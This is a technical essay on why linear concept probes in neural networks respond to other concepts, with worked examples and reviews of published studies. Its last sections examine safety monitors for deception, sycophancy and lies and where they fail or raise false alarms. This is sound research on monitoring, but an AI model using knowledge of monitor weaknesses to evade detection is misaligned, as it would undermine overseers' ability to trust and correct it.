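The most direct remedy for leakage from co-occurrence is to choose examples so that the other concept is equally common in both classes. The gap g_2 is then zero and drops out of the mean difference. The leakage from the angle between the directions remains, so the mean difference becomes a matched reading.

How one balances the examples matters for the discriminant. Leaving out every email that mentions a refund also makes the gap zero, but the refund value then never varies, and the discriminant cannot learn to turn away from it. Including refunds in half of both classes removes the gap and preserves the variation. The following responses to refunds are for a noise variance of 0.05, again with a response of 1 to complaints:

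| Angle between the directions | Refunds in complaints / other emails | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 80% / 50% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 80° | 80% / 50% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 80° | 50% / 50% | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 80° | 0% / 0% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The discriminant reduces both kinds of leakage when it is trained on balanced examples that include the second concept. If the examples leave out the second concept, the discriminant does no better than the mean difference.

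Balancing the number of examples is much easier than balancing their content. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, on the image network ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images without the object in which the probe wrongly detected it, and trained a second probe to tell these from ordinary negatives. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the first probe and 50 percent for guessing. The average cosine between the two probes was 0.62.

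Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the original probes rely heavily on other things that tend to appear with the object. The experiment alone does not establish this, because the second probe was trained on images chosen using the first. Even a probe without leakage gives some false alarms when noise happens to point along its direction, and a second probe trained on those images would learn the same direction. The images that the researchers generated to produce a high reading are better evidence, since those for the car probe contained vegetation and pieces of road.

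Adding the false alarms to the negative training examples makes the probe respond less to whatever caused them, even if no one has identified the cause. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead tried removing the second probe's direction from the first, after which the images for cars showed far less road and vegetation. This can also remove part of the target if the two probes share it, so adding the false alarms as negatives seems safer.

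The choice of ordinary negatives can also change what a probe learns. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. These vectors were 50 to 65 percent accurate with random images as negatives, and 60 to 75 percent accurate with images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Vectors for irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90 percent, so a probe for a medical feature could easily learn something simpler instead.

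### Fitting several concepts together

If the other concepts are labelled too, one can estimate all the directions together. But fitting all the probes in one least-squares regression that predicts the labels from the activations gives the same probes as fitting each one alone, because the total squared error is a sum with a separate term for each probe.

The regression has to predict the activations from all the labels instead. Haufe and colleagues call this a forward model, because it describes how the concepts produce the data. Each concept's coefficients estimate what that concept adds to the activations when the others are held constant. In the email example, this amounts to comparing complaints with other emails twice, once among emails that mention refunds and once among those that don't. The difference in activations is a_1 in both groups, because refunds no longer contribute to it.

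After estimating the directions, one can choose a dual vector or a least-squares probe. This approach handles the two sources of leakage separately. The regression corrects for co-occurrence, and the choice of probe deals with overlap between the directions. The approach also works with unbalanced examples, as long as each concept sometimes appears without the other.

The estimates become less precise when concepts rarely occur apart. For two concepts with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated direction grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. If red and triangle always occur together, no method can separate them using those examples. The regression also assumes that the concepts' contributions to the activations add up, and it corrects only for concepts that have labels.

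### Forcing the vectors to be perpendicular

A third remedy requires the learned vectors to be at right angles to each other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Many of the attributes are correlated. For example, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men.

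The researchers trained two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, to recognise blond hair and computed a mean difference for each attribute in the last convolutional layer. They then adjusted all 40 vectors for 300 rounds of training to minimise

fitting error + α × (sum of squared cosines between different vectors)

The first term keeps each vector close to its mean difference, and the second penalises pairs of vectors that aren't perpendicular. The full penalty also keeps the vectors at length 1. With α = 0.01, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular. The average AUROC typically rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value.

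The effect on accuracy differed between attributes. In VGG16, the vector for pale skin improved the most, the one for "young" worsened the most, and the one for black hair hardly changed. When Erogullari and colleagues started from random vectors instead and varied α, values between 0.0001 and 1 gave both perpendicular vectors and a high AUROC. At much larger values, the AUROC dropped sharply because the penalty outweighed the fit to the labels.

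The test photographs contain the same correlations as the training set, so AUROC can remain stable even if leakage remains. Photographs with unusual combinations of concepts are a better test of leakage.

Erogullari and colleagues did change the combinations in another experiment. They added a timestamp to 40 percent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, so that the network would learn to associate timestamps with blond hair. They also added a white box to 50 percent of the photographs with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without. By the formula for the mean difference, the timestamp vector contains the box direction with a weight of 0.4 (0.5 minus 0.1), along with part of everything else that distinguishes blond people from the rest.

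To correct the network, they removed the timestamp vector from its activations. When they used the ordinary mean difference as this vector, accuracy improved slightly on photographs that all had timestamps but fell considerably on clean photographs. The perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both. In a separate test with an image generator, adding the ordinary necktie vector to a face also produced moustaches and glasses in some examples, while the perpendicular vector added mainly the necktie.

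These results make sense if the network stores the concepts at right angles and the examples make the learned vectors overlap. The two mean differences from before, a_1 + ρa_2 and a_2 + ρa_1, lean towards each other by the same angle, so the closest perpendicular pair points exactly along a_1 and a_2. The angles can differ, however. If the first vector contains the second concept with a weight of 0.4 and the second contains the first with a weight of 0.1, the closest perpendicular pair is 8 degrees away from a_1 and a_2, which leaves responses of 0.14 and −0.14 to the other concept.

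When the true directions overlap, requiring the estimates to be perpendicular introduces its own error. Suppose two feature directions are 60 degrees apart and the examples are perfectly balanced, so the mean differences estimate the directions correctly. Making them perpendicular turns each one 15 degrees away from its true direction, so they describe what the network adds less accurately. They become better probes, because their response to the other concept falls from 0.5 to 0.27 of the response to their own, but they are still worse than the dual vectors, which are 120 degrees apart and don't respond to the other concept at all.

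The CelebA attributes include "no beard", "goatee" and "moustache", and a network could plausibly represent the first as roughly opposite to the other two. Making all three directions perpendicular could discard something the network represents. Erogullari and colleagues allow a different penalty for each pair, so a researcher could leave such pairs unpenalised. But the researcher cannot tell from the angles between the mean differences which pairs overlap in the network and which overlap only in the examples. A joint regression on the labels can help distinguish them, and the researcher can then compute suitable probes from its estimates without forcing directions to be perpendicular.

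## Measuring leakage in a trained network

Researchers can measure leakage directly, however the probes were trained, by changing one concept in the input, keeping the others fixed, and recording how much each probe's reading changes. Under the additive model, increasing concept j by one unit changes probe i's reading by b_i·a_j, so the test measures this quantity without an estimate of the feature directions.

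### Changing one concept at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept. For refunds, a pair could be an email that asks for a refund and a copy that asks for a delivery date instead. These texts must be new to the probes.
2. Run both versions through the network and subtract each probe's reading of one from its reading of the other. Any constant in the probe cancels.
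3. Average the differences over the pairs.
4. Divide each average by the probe's own gap, which is its average change when its own concept goes from absent to present.

If Δ_j is the average change in the activation vector when concept j appears, the result for probe i is

R_ij = (b_i·Δ_j) / (b_i·Δ_i)

The results form a table with a row for each probe, a column for each concept, and ones on the diagonal. Dividing by the probe's own gap makes the rows comparable, because multiplying a probe vector by 10 doesn't change its row. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) scale steering vectors in a similar way, so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without a behaviour to the average with it.

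Adding a refund to an email may also change its length, tone or vocabulary. An extra column for pairs that differ only in wording shows how much the readings change when no listed concept does. It also helps to make each edit in texts with and without the probe's target. If adding a refund changes the complaint probe's reading only in emails that already complain, the additive model fails for these two concepts and a single number can't describe the leakage.

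### An invented example

Suppose a company has four probes for customer emails and tests each edit on 100 pairs. All the numbers in this table are invented. The last column gives the typical standard error of the entries in the row:

| Probe | Complaint added | Refund added | Urgency added | Sarcasm added | Only reworded | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
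| Refund | 0.06 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Urgency | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Sarcasm | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The complaint probe clearly leaks. Mentioning a refund moves its reading by 0.30 of its gap, or ten standard errors, while rewording an email barely moves it. The leakage is much weaker the other way round, since adding a complaint moves the refund probe's reading by only 0.06.

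A response of 0.30 can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the readings of emails without a complaint are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the cut-off is 0.5. The probe then raises a false alarm on 2.3 percent of these emails. A refund shifts the mean to 0.30, which raises the false-alarm rate to 21 percent.

The urgency probe's response of 0.15 to refunds could easily be noise, because it is little more than one standard error and rewording alone produces 0.10. Cutting the standard error from 0.12 to 0.03 would take 16 times as many pairs, or 1,600. Large tables will also have some entries that look like leakage by chance. A table for 100 probes has 9,900 off-diagonal entries, and about 450 of them would exceed two standard errors even if nothing leaked.

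Leakage that depends on context can also average out to near zero. If refunds raise a reading in angry emails and lower it in friendly ones, the changes may cancel in the average even though individual readings change a lot. One can check for this by comparing the spread of these changes with the spread of the changes caused by rewording.

The sarcasm probe responds more to complaints than to sarcasm. Strong leakage could cause this, but so could bad labels. Perhaps the people who labelled the training emails marked angry complaints as sarcastic. A probe trained on bad labels typically scores well on those labels, but its output barely changes when the concept itself varies. This small gap inflates every entry in the probe's row, along with the standard errors. To test the two explanations, the company could relabel a sample by hand or train a new probe on pairs that differ only in sarcasm.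 If the new probe has a clear gap and responds weakly to complaints, the old labels caused the problem.

Correct labels can still track something other than the intended concept. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning probe to distinguish questions that need several steps from questions that need one fact, then traced which learned features contributed to its reading. One feature appeared for 71 of the multi-step questions and none of the single-fact questions, but it responded to phrases that offer a choice, such as "formal or casual". The probe could therefore get part of its score from how the questions were worded.

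A probe can also memorise which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by training a control probe on the same inputs, with a random label for each word, and subtracting its score on new examples from the real probe's score.

The table shows how much leakage there is but not how much comes from unbalanced training examples and how much from overlap that the probe does not cancel. To separate the two, one can train the same kind of probe on examples in which refunds are equally common with and without complaints. If the response to refunds falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the unbalanced examples caused about 0.25 of it and the overlap caused the remaining 0.05. This split is approximate because a discriminant trades leakage off against noise, and may do so differently on the new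 examples.

### Why angles between probes are a poor substitute

Leakage depends on b_i·a_j, so comparing the probe vectors b_i and b_j with each other can't replace the pairs, because the angle between them doesn't involve a_j. For example, the dual vectors for two concepts 60 degrees apart have a cosine of −0.5 but leak nothing, and perpendicular probes from Gram–Schmidt can leak a lot.

Angles also depend on the units of the activations. Take the earlier pair of feature directions, (1, 0) and (0.174, 0.985), which are 80 degrees apart. Now multiply the first entry of every activation vector by a constant, and adjust the probes so that their readings stay the same:

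| First entry multiplied by | Angle between feature directions | Angle between dual vectors | Response of the probe that was (1, 0) to concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 87° | 93° | 0.174 |
| 1 | 80° | 100° | 0.174 |
| 3 | 62° | 118° | 0.174 |

The same holds for any invertible linear change of coordinates. Suppose someone replaces h with Th, where T is an invertible matrix. The feature direction a_j becomes Ta_j, and the probe that gives the same readings as before is (Tᵀ)⁻¹b_i. The response is

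((Tᵀ)⁻¹b_i)·(Ta_j) = b_iᵀT⁻¹Ta_j = b_i·a_j

If the next layer reads the activations linearly, its weights can compensate for the change in the same way, so the network's outputs stay the same. Neither set of angles is then more correct. Researchers often make such changes. For example, Bajwa and Poesio standardize the activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one before fitting a logistic regression.

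Rescaling the activations before training a probe can still change the leakage. The mean difference Δ becomes TΔ, which generally gives different readings. Readings from probes trained with a penalty on large weights also change. The Fisher discriminant S⁻¹Δ, however, gives the same readings, because it becomes (TSTᵀ)⁻¹TΔ = (Tᵀ)⁻¹S⁻¹Δ.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) address the choice of coordinates in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of its final activation vector with a vector for that word. The scores stay the same if one multiplies the activations by T and the word vectors by (Tᵀ)⁻¹, so the ordinary inner product between two word vectors has no special meaning. Park and colleagues instead define a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary freely of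 each other, such as the language and the gender of a word, are at right angles. Under certain assumptions, one can compute it from K, the covariance matrix of the word vectors:

⟨u_i, u_j⟩ = u_iᵀK⁻¹u_j

Here u_i is the direction in which word vectors differ when concept i changes. It works as a probe on the activations, and moving the activations along K⁻¹u_j changes concept j. The causal inner product therefore has the form b_i·a_j, which is why it does not depend on the coordinates.

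However, the causal inner product is defined to make the directions of freely varying concepts perpendicular. Finding that two such directions are nearly perpendicular under it supports the use of K⁻¹, but does not show that they are perpendicular in the network's original coordinates. The method also covers only concepts that can be expressed by changing the output word, so it cannot replace the response table for a concept such as deception.

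Centring also matters when the vectors are activations or averages of activations. Suppose two activation vectors share a background component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, orthogonal to the background and to the other's. Their cosine is 9/10, and subtracting the background reduces it to zero. The differences Δ_j in the response table are unaffected because the background cancels.

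The choice of negative examples can change even the sign of the cosine between two probe vectors. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe on the language model OLMo-2 1B for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The average cosine between the probe vectors was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the part the vectors share as a sign that the model integrates its moral concepts.

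The training examples may also contribute to this. Each probe learned to tell one kind of moral sentence from neutral sentences, so anything that moral sentences have in common could enter all six vectors. Suppose the six mean differences consist of one shared component and six separate components at right angles, and the cosine between any two mean differences is 0.26. If each probe on the same network instead used the other five kinds of moral sentence as negatives, the shared component would cancel and the cosines would become −0.2.

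With only 64 training examples for 2,049 parameters, the probe vectors could also be noisy. Reblitz-Richardson checks this by retraining each probe on 200 random resamples of the pairs and measuring how far its direction moves. This check is worth doing before interpreting any angle, but it cannot detect a bias that all the resamples share.

### Angles after orthogonalisation

Palit and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then applied Gram–Schmidt to the probe directions. After this step, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions was 0.069. They take this as confirmation that the directions are orthogonal in the model itself and that the processing did not make them so.

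The measurement cannot support this conclusion, because Gram–Schmidt makes any set of linearly independent vectors perpendicular. Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 have a cosine of 0 afterwards, and so do two with a cosine of 0.01. The result is the same whatever the network does. (Exact Gram–Schmidt within one layer would in fact give zero, so the 0.069 presumably comes from another step or from comparing different layers.)

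The cosines from before the procedure and the length each vector lost would be more informative. A vector that keeps 99 percent of its length was already within about 8 degrees of a right angle to the span of the earlier directions. Even then, small cosines are expected by chance, since the largest absolute cosine between any two of four random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically be about 0.03.

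### When leakage helps

Leakage between correlated concepts can also reinforce the signal. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests this on Wikipedia articles. Each input lists which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of 20 text segments. The network compresses this list into a much shorter activation vector and is trained to recover it by reading each word along its own direction.

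Words that often occur together had similar directions. With 200 dimensions, the words formed visible clusters of verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near December and "summer" near the months it usually appears with. A mention of December therefore helps the network recover "Christmas".

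The linear version of the network shows how far this can go. If the main patterns that it keeps describe the data completely, the leakage into word i is exactly

(1 − ‖a_i‖²) z_i

with every z_j measured from its average. The direct response is ‖a_i‖² z_i, so the two add up to the correct value. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, a word's average response to itself is therefore only 0.1, and the other 0.9 of a correct reading has to come from other words. Real text only approximates this condition, so some error remains.

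A penalty on large weights favours this solution because its vectors are shorter. Their squared lengths add up to 1,000, whereas the sum would be 10,000 if every word had a response of 1 to itself.

The same leakage can be misleading on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that the leakage matches the signal less well when the correlations in new text differ from those in training. The response table is designed to break these correlations, so a probe can look inaccurate in the table and still be accurate on ordinary text.

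### Do smaller angles predict errors?

If overlapping concepts interfere inside a network, the network should make more mistakes on inputs that combine them. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict such mistakes without running the network on the combined inputs. They estimated a vector for each concept from inputs that contain the concept but not the combination being tested. For each concept in a combination, they added up the absolute cosines between its vector and those of the other concepts. The interference score is the largest of these sums, divided by the number of concepts.

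They tested the score in three settings:

- **Synthetic commands.** Small transformers learned to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The networks had 8 to 64 dimensions and saw between 4 and 80 percent of the distinct commands in training. The vector for a word was its average activation across commands.
- **Multi-step questions.** Language models answered questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, and took a vector from each step.
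- **Multilingual facts.** Models recalled facts in ten languages. The vector for the fact came from the English question, and a subspace estimated from ordinary text represented the language.

Lu and colleagues ranked the inputs from the highest interference score to the lowest and checked whether the mistakes came first. The measure in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of mistakes among the top-ranked inputs, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking would score the same as the overall failure rate. These are some of the results:

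| Task | Model | Failure rate | Score of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, 4% seen in training | 12 dimensions | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| Commands, 16% seen in training | 8 dimensions | 0.234 | 0.257 |
| Multi-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Multi-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Multi-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
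| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Smaller angles went with more errors in nearly every case. For facts, the ranking did better than the failure rate in all ten languages on Llama-3.2-3B and in 19 of 20 language-model combinations across two other models. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store some facts directly in Chinese.

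Interference has a fairly weak negative correlation with correctness on individual inputs. On multi-step questions, the correlation was −0.21 for Llama-3.2-3B, so interference accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in correctness. The correlations for facts ranged from −0.08 in Chinese to −0.29 in Dutch.

The result for multi-step questions also depends on centring. Without it, the correlation changed from −0.21 to +0.18 and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. Lu and colleagues explain that the questions fall into groups that differ in average angle and difficulty. Within each group, smaller angles go with more errors, but the differences between groups hide this when all the questions are pooled. Subtracting each group's average activation removes the problem. The explanation is convincing, but it implies that the raw angle between two activations is a poor predictor of whether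 a model will combine the concepts correctly.

### Whether the angles cause the errors

These experiments did not vary the angles between concept vectors, so the evidence is correlational. Two concepts may have similar vectors because they are hard to tell apart in the training data, and that difficulty could also cause the errors. The vectors also contain whatever else the inputs have in common.

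Lu and colleagues rule out several simpler explanations for the pattern in the synthetic commands. The pattern generally persisted among commands with the same number of concepts. Interference also correlated more strongly with correctness than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of the 13 cases they compared.

The most informative test compared 75 networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. If the data alone determined which commands are hard, a ranking from one network should predict another network's errors as well as that other network's own ranking does. On average, a network's own ranking came 42nd out of 75, where 75 is the best, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant, so each network's own geometry carries some information about its errors. But a network's own ranking beats only about 55 percent of the rankings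 from other networks, so most of the predictive power seems to come from what the networks share.

The mechanism that Lu and colleagues propose is also open to doubt. If a later layer reads a concept with a slightly wrong vector, the extra error is at most the size of that mistake times the length of the activation vector. Similar directions add up to a longer vector and so raise this bound, but for two concepts of value 1, the length rises only from 1.41 when the directions are 90 degrees apart to 1.93 when they are 30 degrees apart. Opposing directions would shorten the vector and lower the bound, but the interference score treats them like similar directions because it uses absolute cosines.

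Helpful leakage could also weaken the relationship. On OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily over the 10 percent of multi-step questions with the highest scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar concepts may support each other, as in the word network.

A direct test would be to train two small networks on the same commands and add a penalty to one of them that pushes the directions for "jump" and "twice" apart. If the network with the penalty made fewer errors than the other on commands that combine these words, but not on other commands, that would be good evidence that the angle between the directions affects the error rate.

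### Orthogonality in vision models

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that image models must represent different concepts in directions at right angles if linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts are to work on all of them. For example, a classifier might learn shapes from red squares and blue circles, and then have to recognise a blue square. The argument also requires a classifier to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it learned from.

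For concepts with two values and the usual training method, they prove that the activation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the changes for different concepts must be perpendicular. In outline, training drives each classifier towards the widest possible margin between the two classes. The equal-probability requirement then forces the probe to lie along its own concept's change, which makes it a matched reading. A matched reading ignores the other concepts only if their directions are perpendicular to it. This result doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues' finding that linear readings can be accurate when directions nearly coincide, because the probes they consider can point in any direction.

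Uselis and colleagues measured how closely three families of image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO) fit this description, using collections of images that vary features such as shape, colour and position. The average cosine between the directions of change for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 (about 83 to 85 degrees), and 0.32 (about 71 degrees) in an untrained network. A sum of one vector per concept explained 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variation in the activations, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline.

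To test generalisation, they trained linear classifiers on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Models whose activations were closer to a simple sum did better. This doesn't show that more orthogonal models generalise better, because the correlation is with closeness to a sum, not with the angles between concept directions. The models also differ in size, training data and much else.

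### Do safety probes respond to the wrong concepts?

False alarms are the main practical consequence of leakage for a safety monitor, and their measured rate depends heavily on the text used. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a cut-off that gave false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary chats unrelated to deception. At that cut-off, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. Ordinary chats rarely contain the concepts most likely to leak, so the false alarm rate may be higher on text that does contain them.

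Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of these deception probes on honest text that resembles deception, including sarcasm, role-play, recitation and translation, and reported high false-alarm rates. A probe with a 1 percent false-alarm rate on ordinary chats can therefore still be unreliable on fiction or satire, like the deception probe in the earlier example about novels.

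Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the probes on examples like those used in training and on other datasets. The last column of the table converts the AUROC on the new set into a false-alarm rate, on the assumption that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread:

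| Probe and new test set | Best AUROC on familiar examples | Best AUROC on the new set | Estimated false alarms when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answers with different instructions | 1.000 | 0.992 | 2% |
| Deception, role-play with different answers | 1.000 | 0.706 | 70% |
| High-stakes situations, real conversations | 0.996 | 0.774 | 59% |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 | 35% |

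The deception probes did well on the test that resembled their training examples, in which only the instructions to the model made an answer deceptive. They did much worse when the answers themselves differed. Leakage may explain part of the drop, but so may a weaker signal or a different text format. Model size may also matter, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on the same role-play test with a 70-billion-parameter model.

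The sycophancy result shows why related concepts need their own test. All the sycophantic replies in the training data agree with the user, but so do 29 percent of the honest replies, because the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would raise a false alarm every time the model correctly agreed with someone. It would still score a sycophantic reply above the 71 percent of honest replies that disagree, and equal to the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. The best probe's AUROC on the arithmetic test was 0.879, which would be only slightly better if that test had the same mix of replies. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not compare sycophantic with genuine agreement, so detecting agreement could account for most of the score on arithmetic.

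A probe for harmful language could fail in a similar way. Palit and colleagues found that two first-layer features explain much of their toxicity probe's reading. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. A probe that relies on such words would probably also react to a harassment report that quotes them, though Palit and colleagues did not measure false alarms of this kind.

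*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where the leakage comes from. It tests eight existing linear probes for truth, lies and deception. In the first experiment, three language models answered questions while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to flag the false answers. They did especially badly when true and false answers followed the same instructions to play the character, so that the instructions no longer revealed which answers were false.

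To find out what the probes were reading instead, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another concept:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model considers a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, so the true answer contradicts the character.
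- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed on at least one dataset. Many strongly tracked concepts that correlated with truth in their training examples, such as compliance or likelihood.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the answers conflict with the instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall, so overlap between the directions does not make failure unavoidable. The earlier probes more likely failed because of their training examples. Overlap may still have contributed to their errors, because the new examples could also have taught the new probe to cancel it.

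A probe can pass these tests and still have leakage. Let r be the probe's response to compliance, in units of its gap for truth. On the compliance dataset, the true answer adds 1 to the reading and the false answer adds r, so the probe ranks them the wrong way round only if r is above 1. A probe with an r of 0.5 would still usually rank the true answer higher, even though compliance moves its reading half as far as truth does.
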